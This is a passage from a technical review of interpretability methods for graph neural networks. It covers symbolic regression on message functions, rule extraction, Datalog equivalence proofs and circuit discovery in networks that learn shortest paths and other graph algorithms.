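Suppose *x* is true and supports the clause $x \lor y \lor z$. The researcher moves the state of *x* along the first component in small steps from true to false, moves the state of ¬*x* the opposite way, and measures how far *y* moves towards true in the next iteration. In the relaxation, the clause's pull on *y* is $(1-u_x)/4$ because *z* is false, whereas a local search uses only the truth value of *x*.

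| Position of *x* | Pull on *y* in the relaxation | Clause in a local search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | satisfied |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | satisfied |
| 0.1 | 0.225 | satisfied |
| −0.1 | 0.275 | unsatisfied |
| −1 | 0.5 | unsatisfied |

If the network is running the relaxation, *y* should respond gradually, well before *x* changes sign, whereas under local search it should change little until *x* crosses zero and then change suddenly. A neural network will probably smooth out any sudden change, so the researcher would need to test many values of *x* around zero to distinguish a steep curve from a straight line. A gradual response before iteration 30 and a steep one afterwards would mean that the relaxation describes the earlier phase and local search the later one.

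A second measurement starts from a solved formula and pushes one variable all the way to the wrong value. If the variable supported six clauses, the relaxation pulls it back six times as strongly as if it had supported one. The number makes little difference to WalkSAT's first step. Every unsatisfied clause now contains this variable, and flipping it back breaks no clause, so it is a candidate in either case. The textbook rewrite ignores unsatisfied clauses, so the displaced variable would be only one of many without support and might not return for a long time.

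The shift has to include the LSTM's memory vector, or the next update may restore the old value. One way is to copy both vectors from a literal that reached the desired position in another run. Shifts of the same size in random directions would show how much any disturbance affects *y*.

The first component may also be the wrong direction to shift, since Shoham and colleagues chose it for its variance, not its effect on later iterations. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, describes an alternative called distributed alignment search. This method learns a direction from counterfactual examples, which specify how the output should change when one quantity changes. For NeuroSAT, researchers could train it on pairs of runs that differ in the value of one variable, then repeat the shifts along the direction it finds.

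## Extracting formulas and logical rules from trained networks

Shoham and colleagues wrote out by hand the algorithm they attributed to NeuroSAT. Other researchers search for such a description automatically. They record the inputs and outputs of one part of a trained network, such as the message function, and look for a short formula or logical rule that gives the same outputs. They can then replace that part with the formula and check whether the predictions are still as good.

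A formula that predicts the data as well as the network does may describe the task instead of the network. For example, if a network has learned the law of gravity imperfectly, the true law will predict the motion of planets at least as well as the network. A stricter test is whether the formula also reproduces the network's mistakes.

### Searching for a formula

The usual method is symbolic regression. Programs such as Eureqa and PySR build short random expressions from variables, constants and operators, keep those that fit the data best, and alter and recombine them over many generations. The number of possible expressions grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search fails on raw data about many interacting objects.

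Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a graph network to split the search for formulas into smaller searches. If the message function and the update function each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained network supplies inputs and outputs for each function, so the researchers can search for each formula separately, which leaves two billion candidates. When they gave Eureqa the raw data for six particles without a network, it returned a meaningless equation that fitted poorly.

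### Forces between simulated particles

Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles under several force laws and trained networks to predict each particle's acceleration. Each particle was a node with links to all the others. The network summed the messages arriving at a node, and the update function *U* turned the sum into an acceleration. The forces on a particle also add up, so the messages might correspond to forces.

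Their argument for this assumes that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and it ignores mass. With one other particle present, *U* must turn the message $m_1$ into the force $f_1$. With two, it must turn $m_1 + m_2$ into $f_1 + f_2$. Therefore

$$U(m_1 + m_2) = U(m_1) + U(m_2),$$

which makes *U* linear. If a message has as many components as the force and *U* is invertible, the message is simply the force in other coordinates.

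A message with 100 components can also contain numbers that *U* ignores. The researchers therefore compared an unconstrained network that had 100 message components with two others. One had a bottleneck of two or three message components, matching the number of dimensions in the simulation. The other had 100 components and a penalty on their average absolute value, which pushes unneeded components towards zero. The researchers then measured how well a linear combination of the true force components predicted the message components that varied most. The table shows the results for two-dimensional simulations, with the error in predicted acceleration in brackets.

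| Force | Unconstrained | Bottleneck | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*r* | *R*² 0.000 (0.077) | *R*² 1.000 (0.069) | *R*² 1.000 (0.079) |
| 1/*r*² | 0.004 (1.6) | 0.993 (1.6) | 0.990 (1.2) |
| Spring | 0.032 (0.047) | 1.000 (0.046) | 1.000 (0.045) |
| Electric charge | 0.016 (49) | 0.947 (50) | 0.004 (52) |

The unconstrained networks predicted about as well as the others, but their main message components looked nothing like forces. These networks may still have computed forces. By the argument above, a linear probe could recover the force from any perfect network's messages, however many components the messages have. Cranmer and colleagues measured the reverse, how well the force predicts the messages, and that score is low whenever the messages also contain other information. The constraint may have made the forces easier to read without changing how the network used them.

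The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the component that varied most. They gave the search the masses, the charges, the displacements Δ*x* and Δ*y*, and the distance *r*. The program returned the best formula at each level of complexity *c*, roughly the number of symbols. They chose the one with the highest value of

$$-\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta c},$$

which rewards a large fall in error for a small increase in complexity. These are some of the candidates for the 1/*r* force in the bottleneck network, with $m_2$ as the mass of the sending particle:

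| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-34.8\,\Delta x / r^2$ | 8 | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| $-15.6\, m_2 \Delta x / r^2$ | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| $(\Delta y - 15.6\, m_2 \Delta x)/r^2$ | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| $(10.7\,\Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x)/r^2$ | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| $(4.59\, m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x)/r^2$ | 16 | 0.47 | **0.84** |
| the same, minus 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

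The selected formula gives the component of the true force along an axis tilted relative to the *x* and *y* axes. It divides by *r*² because Δ*x*/*r* and Δ*y*/*r* give the force's direction, and its strength is proportional to 1/*r*.

The formula also shows which part of the network does each calculation. The force between two particles depends on both masses, but the formula omits the receiving particle's mass. Dividing the force by that mass to get the acceleration cancels it, so the network's messages are contributions to the acceleration. For springs, whose force doesn't depend on mass, the extracted message contains no mass, so the update function must divide by the receiving particle's mass. The accelerations alone would not reveal this difference.

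PySR recovered the correct law in all eight test cases for the bottleneck networks, in six for the penalised networks and in none for the unconstrained ones. Success also depended on the search program. PySR found the law for three-dimensional springs in a network that added noise to its messages, whereas Cranmer and colleagues reported that Eureqa failed on the same case.

### A formula that outperformed its network

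The researchers next tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the surroundings of a halo are. They used a simulation with 215,854 halos and linked those within a certain distance of each other. Under the penalty, only one of the 100 message components still varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on the message and update functions gave

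$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}},$$

where *M* is a halo's mass and $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos. Its average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

The two formulas are more similar than they look. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, so a neighbour's weight drops from 99% of its maximum at 0.8 times a certain radius to about 2% at 1.2 times that radius. This is nearly a hard cutoff, and the hand-designed formula also adds up the mass within a cutoff, which the researchers set at 20 distance units. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the radius to the data.

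Cranmer and colleagues repeated the experiment without the densest 20% of halos and obtained the same form of expression. The network's average error was 0.0634 on the training halos and 0.142 on the withheld ones, compared with 0.0811 and 0.0892 for the formula. They present this as a success because the formula generalises better than the network it came from.

The same numbers are evidence that the formula does not match what the network computes. On the withheld halos, the network's average error is 0.053 larger than the formula's, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average. On the training halos, they must differ by at least 0.018 on average. The formula leaves out something that helped the network on the training halos and probably hurt it on the withheld ones.

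After the search, the researchers refitted the constants to the simulation data to remove errors that had built up over two rounds of approximation. This makes sense for finding a law of nature, but it fits the formula to the task rather than to the network. To test how well the formula describes the network, one would fit the constants to the network's outputs and compare the formula's predictions with the network's for each halo.

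### Later work on physical laws

Later studies extended the method. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes a follow-up in which a graph network learned from 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and large moons. The extracted force law was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) replaced the bottleneck with a method that prunes message components during training, so the researcher needn't know the number of dimensions beforehand. They recovered the laws for springs, charges, and both 1/*r* and 1/*r*² forces. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) applies symbolic regression to a message function to find differential equations. Because all pairs of nodes share the function, the search doesn't get harder as nodes gain neighbours.

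*Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) comes closest to identifying an algorithm. Its network learned to simulate how heat spreads from examples produced by a first-order finite-volume scheme, a standard method that updates each cell of a mesh using the flows across that cell's borders. Symbolic regression on the network's aggregation and update functions recovered exactly that scheme.

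Other results show that extracting a correct formula depends heavily on the network's design. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) attributes the method's success to the sparsity constraint and to the fact that messages can naturally be interpreted as forces. A network without separate message functions may have no comparable component to interpret. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on planetary motion. The predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression on them gave a different force law for each sample instead of Newton's.

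A failed search doesn't prove that the network lacks a simple law, because the search may be too weak to find it. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a control for this, although its network does not pass messages. The researchers first ran the search on the true law for the energy of three particles and recovered it almost exactly. When they supplied only the three distances, without the cosines of the angles, the best formula reached an *R*² of about 0.4. The three sides of a triangle determine its angles, so the distances were sufficient to express the law, but the search didn't find it.

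SymTorch also lets the rest of a network continue training after a formula has replaced one part. Any accuracy regained this way is poor evidence that the formula matched the original part, because the other parts have adapted to it.

### Networks built to be readable

Symbolic regression suits messages that are smooth functions of numbers, but many graph algorithms make yes-or-no decisions instead. For these, *Algorithmic Concept-Based Explainable Reasoning* (Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses networks that compute their outputs from a small set of concepts, such as "has a visited neighbour". After each round of message passing, one decoder turns a node's state into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, and a second decoder computes the output from these values alone. The researchers chose the concepts and trained the network to predict them along with the steps of the algorithm.

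They tested three algorithms. Besides breadth-first search, one was a parallel colouring method, in which a node with priority takes the lowest colour that none of its neighbours has. The other was Kruskal's algorithm, which builds a minimum spanning tree by considering edges from lightest to heaviest and adding each one that joins two separate parts. In words, some of the extracted rules are:

| Algorithm | Rule for the output | Rule for continuing |
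|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | A node counts as visited if it has a visited neighbour. | Some unvisited node has a visited neighbour. |
| Colouring | A node has colour 2 if colour 1 occurs among its neighbours, colour 2 does not, and the node either already has a colour or has priority. | Some node has no colour. |
| Kruskal's | An edge is in the tree if it was there already, or if the algorithm has considered all lighter edges and the edge joins two separate parts. | Not learned (fixed number of steps) |

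The researchers tested the rules by applying them to the concepts the network predicted. The next table shows accuracy on 100-node graphs after training on 20-node graphs for colouring and 8-node graphs for Kruskal's algorithm.

| Measure | Ordinary network | With concepts | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, last step | 99.13% | 99.10% | 99.08% |
| Colouring, when to stop | 95.08% | 98.59% | 98.48% |
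| Kruskal's, last step | 86.69% | 91.29% | 91.15% |

Using the concepts barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, and the rules did about as well as the decoder they replaced. However, the rules cover only the step from concepts to output. They don't describe how the network combines information from all of a node's neighbours to determine whether any has been visited. The network's mistakes largely arise in the part the rules don't describe. In colouring, drops in accuracy coincided with errors in the "has priority" concept, and a version that always received the correct value for it predicted the other concepts almost perfectly.

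The extraction also relied on the correct answers. For the output rules, Georgiev and colleagues used the decoder's weights and the predicted concepts together with the training data's true labels. For the stopping rules, they tried combinations of concepts until one matched the true stopping points, without using the part of the network that decides when to stop. A stopping rule found this way would be correct for the algorithm even if the network stopped for a different reason.

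A rule can be about as accurate as a network and still give different outputs. If each is right in 95% of cases, they agree every time when they make the same mistakes, but only 90% of the time when their mistakes never coincide. Even a rule that agrees with the network almost every time may not describe the algorithm the network uses. He and colleagues found a network that derived reachability from distance, yet the rule for breadth-first search would have matched practically all of its outputs.

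Training a network with concepts changes what it computes, so even a perfect set of rules for such a network would not show what an ordinary network has learned. The same limitation applies to *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026), which builds concepts into networks that classify whole graphs. Georgiev and colleagues excluded shortest-path algorithms because the rules for these algorithms would need sums and minimums, which yes-or-no concepts can't express.

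### Networks that are equivalent to sets of rules

For some ordinary-looking networks, a researcher can prove that a set of rules gives the same output on every possible input. The main work concerns knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Ann works with Bob" as links between nodes. Networks learn to predict missing facts. Datalog, a language of if-then rules, can express such predictions, for example as

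$$\text{worksWith}(x, y) \land \text{winner}(y) \rightarrow \text{notable}(x).$$

A logical rule might classify a person as notable if they work with a prize winner. A rule is sound for a network if, on any input graph, the network predicts every fact that the rule derives. A set of rules is complete if it derives every fact that the network predicts. A set that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network.

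Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* that every monotonic max-sum GNN has an equivalent Datalog program. These networks aggregate by maximum or sum, have no negative weights in their matrices, and use suitable activation functions such as ReLU. They are monotonic in that adding facts to the input never removes a prediction. Researchers can, at least in principle, compute the program from the weights.

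A small layer shows how this works. Suppose it computes

$$h_x = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.6 \times \text{number of prize winners that } x \text{ works with}\big)$$

and predicts that *x* is notable if $h_x$ is at least 1. To check the rule above, a researcher builds the smallest graph that satisfies its conditions, in which Ann works with Bob and Bob is a winner. The layer gives Ann 0.6, so it doesn't predict that she is notable, and the rule is unsound. With two winners the value is 1.2, which suggests the rule

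$$\text{worksWith}(x, y) \land \text{worksWith}(x, z) \land \text{winner}(y) \land \text{winner}(z) \land y \neq z \rightarrow \text{notable}(x).$$

The condition *y* ≠ *z* prevents Bob from being counted twice. The researcher must also test the graphs in which *x* is the same person as *y* or *z*, which also give 1.2. No other graphs need testing, because any larger graph that satisfies the conditions contains one of these small ones, and since no weight is negative, the extra facts cannot lower the value. With maximum aggregation, a second winner would leave the value at 0.6, so rules for such networks need no counting and no conditions like *y* ≠ *z*. Tena Cucala and colleagues also proved a converse for networks with only maximum aggregation, identifying a class of Datalog programs that each have an equivalent network.

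The equivalence covers a single application of the rules. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot express reachability, which requires applying the breadth-first search rule repeatedly.

### Accurate networks with no sound rules

Ordinary training produces negative weights. Suppose the weight for winners is 1.2, but the layer also subtracts 0.5 for every retired colleague. Ann's value with one winner is 1.2, so the original rule passes the test on the small graph. If she also has a retired colleague, her value falls to 0.7 and the network no longer predicts that she is notable. The rule is therefore unsound, and so is every other Datalog rule that concludes "notable", because enough retired colleagues can cancel any number of winners.

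In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general test. The test checks for a type of neighbour, or a chain of links leading to many such neighbours, that can push an output below its threshold however many supporting facts there are. If one exists, no Datalog rule for that output is sound. They applied the test to R-GCN, a popular network for knowledge graphs that sums messages separately for each type of link. To make the task easy, they added facts to two standard knowledge graphs, WN18RR and FB15K-237, using known rules such as "if *R* links *x* to *y*, then so does *S*".

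They also trained versions with every negative weight set to zero after each training step. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of network and the share of the added Datalog rules that were sound for the non-negative version. For the ordinary R-GCN, that share was zero in every row.

| Added rules | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Sound rules, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
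| WN18RR, simple | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN18RR, simple, many more facts | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB15K-237, simple, many more facts | 98.87% | 99.67% | 51.9% |
| WN18RR, simple and with negation | 89.0% | 66.87% | 52% |

A network could thus reach 99.66% accuracy without having any sound rules. Even the non-negative network had learned only about half of the simple rules for FB15K-237 in the strict sense, despite its 99.67% accuracy. The last row shows the drawback of allowing only non-negative weights. Some of the rules in that row apply only if a certain fact is absent, and a monotonic network cannot represent them. Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise, setting only small weights to zero until more than half of the outputs were provably monotonic. On the data in the last row, this gave an accuracy of 69.59%, and 30% of the added Datalog rules were sound.

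The number of sound rules can exaggerate how much a researcher has learned about a network. For the first row, Morris and colleagues found 31 sound rules with one condition and 3,095 with two. Adding a condition to a sound rule leaves it sound, so many of the longer rules are probably weaker versions of the short ones. Sound rules also may not account for all of the network's predictions.

However, the absence of sound rules means less than the paper's title suggests. A single counterexample makes a rule unsound, and that counterexample may require a node with far more neighbours than any in the data. If the layer above subtracted only 0.001 for each retired colleague, the original rule would hold for someone with one winner and 200 retired colleagues and fail only at the 201st. Morris and colleagues suggest more relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. One option would be to report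 the size of the smallest counterexample, which would distinguish a rule that holds on all realistic graphs from one that fails as soon as a single fact is added.

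## Intervening on the network and isolating circuits

A formula or rule can match a network's outputs on every graph anyone tries, even if the network computes them differently. Researchers can change the network's internal values to see which ones the output depends on. They can also remove everything that has no effect, leaving a circuit, which is a small set of units and connections that carries out the behaviour. In a network that computes shortest paths, He and colleagues reduced 18,240 connections to ten.

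### Patching an internal value

The basic intervention is activation patching. A researcher runs the network *f* on an input *x*, overwrites the values of a set *S* of units, and continues the run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the importance of *S* as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where *M* is a single number computed from the output, such as its error, and $\tilde h_S$ are the replacement values. These usually come from a second run on a corrupted input. Some researchers use zero or the unit's average value instead.

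A message's score can depend on the value that replaces it. In the second iteration of Bellman-Ford on the four-node graph, node *a* receives 0 + 4 = 4 from *s* and 1 + 2 = 3 from *b*, and keeps the smaller value, 3. If a researcher overwrites the message from *s* with 5, *a* still holds 3 and the message scores 0, but if they overwrite it with 0, *a* drops to 0 and the message scores 3. Zero is therefore a risky replacement under minimum aggregation, as it was for the explanation methods that scale messages.

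Finding a circuit requires testing many connections. One automated procedure, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the result. Each test needs its own run, so testing *k* components on *n* inputs takes on the order of *nk* runs, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Testing 18,240 connections on the 300 test graphs that He and colleagues used would take about 5.5 million runs.

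### A cheaper estimate from gradients

Attribution patching estimates all the scores at once. For a connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, the estimate is

$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the sending unit's value on the original input and $z_i'$ is its value on the corrupted one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the receiving unit $\psi_j$. Each pair of inputs takes two forward runs and one backward run, regardless of how many connections the network has, so 300 pairs take 900 runs.

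The estimate treats the network as linear around the original input, which works badly for a minimum. Suppose *s* sends *a* a message of 4 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted input, while *b* sends *a* a message of 3 on both. The true effect is that the minimum at *a* drops from 3 to 0. But on the original input, the message from *s* is larger than the one from *b*, so a small change in it doesn't affect the minimum. The derivative with respect to that message is therefore 0, which makes the estimated effect 0.

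A refinement called integrated gradients averages the derivative over *m* points between the corrupted and original input. In the example, the derivative is 0 while the message is between 4 and 3, and 1 while it is between 3 and 0. The average over the range is 3/4, and multiplying it by the change of −4 gives −3, the true effect. In real runs, all inputs change together, so the estimate for one connection is no longer exact. The refinement also takes *m* times as long. He and colleagues used *m* = 20.

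### Adapting the method to graphs

He and colleagues call their method MINAR and know of no earlier attempt at automated circuit discovery in graph networks. A unit in such a network has one value per node, so each connection gets one score per node. MINAR averages these scores:

$$\text{score}_{ij}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\, \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi_v(G), \Phi_v(G')\big).$$

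$|V|$ is the number of nodes and $\Phi_v(G)$ is the network's output at node *v*. The method then averages over all pairs of graphs and takes the absolute value of the result.

The corrupted graph *G′* has the same nodes and edges as *G* and differs only in the numbers attached to them, so every value in one run has a counterpart in the other. For shortest paths, the researchers gave the source a starting value of 1000 and all other nodes 0, the reverse of the usual input, and set every edge weight to 0.

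Picking the connections with the highest scores often produces loose fragments that do not lead from the input to the output. MINAR adds complete paths instead:

1. Take the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit.
2. Among all paths from an input to an output that use this connection, find the one with the highest total score.
3. Add the whole path to the circuit, and repeat until *K* paths are in it.

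The search in step 2 is fast because connections between units only lead forwards. The result always works as a smaller standalone network, so it is easy to test.

He and colleagues compared these scores with two simpler scores for each connection, the size of its weight and the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight (the weight gradient).

### Ten connections that compute two steps

The network that He and colleagues examined has two layers and uses minimum aggregation. Each node state between the layers consists of 8 numbers, and every message and update function has 64 hidden units. The researchers trained it for 20,000 epochs (passes through the training set) with the sparsity penalty from Nerem and colleagues, whose theorem predicts ten non-zero parameters at the lowest possible loss.

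MINAR found ten connections, five for each Bellman-Ford step. In each step, the current distance and the edge weight each enter the same hidden unit through one connection. Three more connections carry the sum through the rest of the message function and, after the network takes the minimum, through the update function.

A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. To test sufficiency, researchers often hold the rest of the network at constant values, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes. He et al. instead ran the circuit as a separate network and measured the error at each node within two steps of the source as $|1 - y_v/\Phi_v|$, where $y_v$ is the correct distance. The table includes two further networks described below.

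| Network | Circuit | Loss, full network | Loss, circuit alone | Loss, circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 10 of 18,240 | 0.0578 | 0.0545 | 21,870.68 |
| Distances, nodes not their own neighbours | 17 of 18,240 | 0.0642 | 0.0599 | not given |
| Distances and reachability | 11 of 18,432 | 0.0519 | 0.0499 | 58,038.17 |

The ten connections alone do slightly better than the full network, so the other 18,230 contribute nothing useful on these graphs. The sufficiency result is strong because a person can also read the ten weights and see that they perform the Bellman-Ford update. The low loss would be hard to explain any other way.

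The size of the loss after removal means little, because the measure divides by the network's output and becomes very large when that output is close to zero. If the correct distance is 6, an output of 0.001 gives an error of 5,999, while an output of 100, which is further from the correct distance, gives an error of 0.94. The loss of 21,871 therefore probably means that the damaged network returns values near zero. That still shows that it no longer computes distances, but an ordinary average error would have been easier to interpret.

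A removal test is also more convincing with a random control. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites an experiment on a language model that had answered a riddle with "Scar". Removing 18 selected neurons lowered the probability of that answer to 0.24, but it stayed at 0.91 when researchers removed 18 random neurons from the same layers. He et al. report no such control. Removing ten random connections from their network would probably change little, because the penalty has pushed most weights towards zero.

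The researchers repeated the training from four other random starting points, and each time they found a circuit that did the same thing with different units. The position of a circuit therefore depends on the random starting point, but the algorithm was the same in all five runs.

### A minimum built from a ReLU

In the main experiment, every node counts as its own neighbour, so the aggregation compares a node's current distance with the new candidates. He and colleagues also trained a network in which nodes were not their own neighbours. Its update function had to make that comparison itself, and the larger circuit of 17 connections shows how it did so. If $x_{\text{nbr}}$ is the best candidate from the neighbours and $x_{\text{self}}$ the node's own value, then

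$$\min(x_{\text{nbr}}, x_{\text{self}}) = x_{\text{nbr}} - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}}).$$

At the source of the four-node graph, the best candidate in the first step is 1000 + 1 = 1001 and the node's own value is 0. The formula correctly gives 1001 − 1001 = 0. At *a*, the candidate is 4 and the node's own value is 1000, so the ReLU returns 0 and the formula gives 4.

One unit in the network passes the candidate forward. Another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5905\,x_{\text{nbr}} - 0.6102\,x_{\text{self}})$, and the next layer subtracts a rescaled version of that unit's output. The two weights are only nearly equal and opposite, so when the candidate exceeds the node's own value by less than about 3%, the unit stays at 0 and the network wrongly keeps the candidate.

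This hardly matters in the first step from the standard starting values. Only the source starts at 0, where the correction is large. The other nodes end the step at slightly more than 1000 at worst, which still works as infinity. Running the network repeatedly, however, could cause errors when small distances are nearly tied. Researchers can predict this without testing such inputs only because the circuit is small enough to read.

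### Why the smallest circuit appears late

The main network did well on large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs. At that stage, the ten connections of the final circuit did not yet do well when tested without the rest of the network, and they reached a low test loss only around epoch 3,000.

MINAR did find a sufficient circuit at epoch 1,000, but it had 73 connections. At epoch 2,000 it had 31, and by epoch 3,000 only the final ten. Test loss barely changed between the first circuit (0.0578) and the second (0.0565). He and colleagues conclude that the extra connections were a working part of the early circuit. They contrast this with other studies, in which training removed leftover circuits that had memorised examples or followed poor rules of thumb.

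A small calculation suggests why penalizing the absolute values of the weights shrinks the circuit without changing what it computes. Suppose a distance has to pass unchanged through a hidden layer. A single unit can do this with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If two units carry half the distance each, the smallest possible penalty is about 2.83, with all four weights at about 0.71. The penalty therefore favours a single unit. Until the second unit is gone, however, testing the first one alone gives half the correct distance.

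If this is what happened, the network was already running Bellman-Ford at epoch 1,000, just with a less compact representation of the numbers. He and colleagues didn't work out what the 73 connections compute, so this remains an inference. The delay was much longer in the network whose nodes were not their own neighbours. Its circuit still had 20 connections at epoch 10,000, and the final version did not work by itself until around epoch 18,000.

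Because of this delay, a circuit can be much easier to find in one trained network than in another with the same test score, depending on how long training continued after the scores stopped improving.

### Reachability derived from distance

The network that He and colleagues trained on both distances and reachability within two steps also received a separate flag for the source, which breadth-first search would need. The circuit that MINAR found has eleven connections and is almost identical to the one for distances. It contains the shortcut mentioned earlier, since the reachability output depends on a single unit *z*, which the distance output also uses:

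$$r = -0.2927\,z + 2.6463.$$

The network calls a node reachable if *r* is positive, and *r* changes sign at *z* = 2.6463 / 0.2927 ≈ 9.04.

The sparsity penalty plausibly explains this shortcut. Each layer contains two small networks, each with two layers of weights, so a separate route from the source flag to the output would need at least eight connections, while the shortcut needs only one once the network has computed distances.

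Predicting which nodes the network gets wrong requires knowing how *z* relates to the real distance *d*, because hidden units can hold distances multiplied by any positive number. If the distance output is $d = \kappa z$, ignoring any small constant, the switch occurs at a real distance of $9.04\,\kappa$. He and colleagues do not report κ, so 9.04 cannot be read as a real distance.

The training data narrow the range of κ. They include paths whose first two edges have weights of up to 4 and 5, so some reachable nodes are at a distance of 9. If the network classifies these correctly, 9/κ is below 9.04 and κ is at least about 0.996. Unreachable nodes hold 1000, so κ must be below about 111 for them to fall on the other side of the switch. The switch therefore lies between real distances of 9 and 1000. The penalty also discourages extreme weights, so κ is more likely to be near 1 than near 100.

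The table below shows how the network would behave on the four-node graph with κ = 1. The last two columns show what happens if every edge weight doubles.

| Node | Two-step distance | *r* | Distance, weights doubled | *r*, weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0 | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| *a* | 3 | 1.77 | 6 | 0.89 |
| *b* | 1 | 2.35 | 2 | 2.06 |
| *c* | 7 | 0.60 | 14 | **−1.45** |

Node *c* becomes "unreachable" although every edge is still there. Breadth-first search ignores weights, so its answer would not change. In general, the circuit misclassifies every node within two steps of the source whose shortest path of at most two edges is longer than 9.04κ.

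The opposite error, labeling an unreachable node "reachable", depends on the number that stands for infinity. If that number is 1000, unreachable nodes are far beyond the switch. Under the rule Veličković and colleagues used in 2019, it would be 7 for the four-node graph, and the circuit would make this error if κ were 1.

On the test graphs, the full network had a reachability accuracy of 1.00, and the circuit alone scored 0.9831. The full network classifies at least 1% more of the nodes correctly, so some connections outside the circuit must help. They may just move the switch a little, or they may use other information on difficult nodes. The formula for *r* describes the circuit exactly but the full network only approximately. Researchers could test how far the full network shares the flaw by multiplying all the edge weights of a test graph by a growing factor and recording the factor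 at which each node's answer changes. He and colleagues report no such test.

With the circuit removed, the network could no longer distinguish between nodes. Without *z*, only the constant 2.6463 remains, so the network classifies every node as reachable. Its accuracy on reachability was still 0.8198 because exactly that share of the test nodes is reachable. On a test set with equal numbers of reachable and unreachable nodes, its accuracy would have been 0.50.

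### One network trained on seven tasks

The shortest-path networks are unusually easy cases because they are small and sparse, and a theorem predicts their circuit. For a harder case, He and colleagues trained one network on seven tasks from the CLRS benchmark. Each task has its own encoder and decoder, but all seven share a processor that the network applies repeatedly. The processor has 99,712 connections and uses maximum aggregation. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes. The table shows accuracy on new graphs.

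| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | 70.73% | 36.42% |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Prim's algorithm (minimum spanning tree) | 81.15% | 48.18% |
| Articulation points | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | 78.68% | 88.22% |

Articulation points are nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph, and bridges are edges with the same property. The network did worst on depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before turning back, a process poorly suited to message passing.

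He and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each of seven tasks and varied the number of selected paths from 10 to 3,000. Ranking connections by weight size did worst on most tasks because it gives the same circuit for all seven. No scoring method was best both here and on the shortest-path network. The simple weight gradient often did better here than both versions of attribution patching, but on the shortest-path network it had been the only method that failed to find the smallest circuit, returning 12 connections instead of 10.

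They then measured how much the circuits for two tasks overlap. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two sets of connections and $W_e$ is the weight of connection *e*, the overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_{e \in C_1 \cap C_2} |W_e|}{\sum_{e \in C_1 \cup C_2} |W_e|}.$$

With 500 selected paths, each circuit contained less than 1% of the processor's connections. The circuits for Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford overlapped considerably, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. Both groups make sense. For example, the textbook methods for finding articulation points and bridges rely on depth-first search. He and colleagues suggest that shared connections may explain why training on related tasks together can help.

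A few large weights can dominate this measure. If two circuits share one connection of weight 3 and each has four others of weight 0.25, their overlap is 3/5, although they share only one of nine connections. Tasks that use the input graph's edge weights may also share connections just because those connections read the edge weights, regardless of how the network uses them afterwards.

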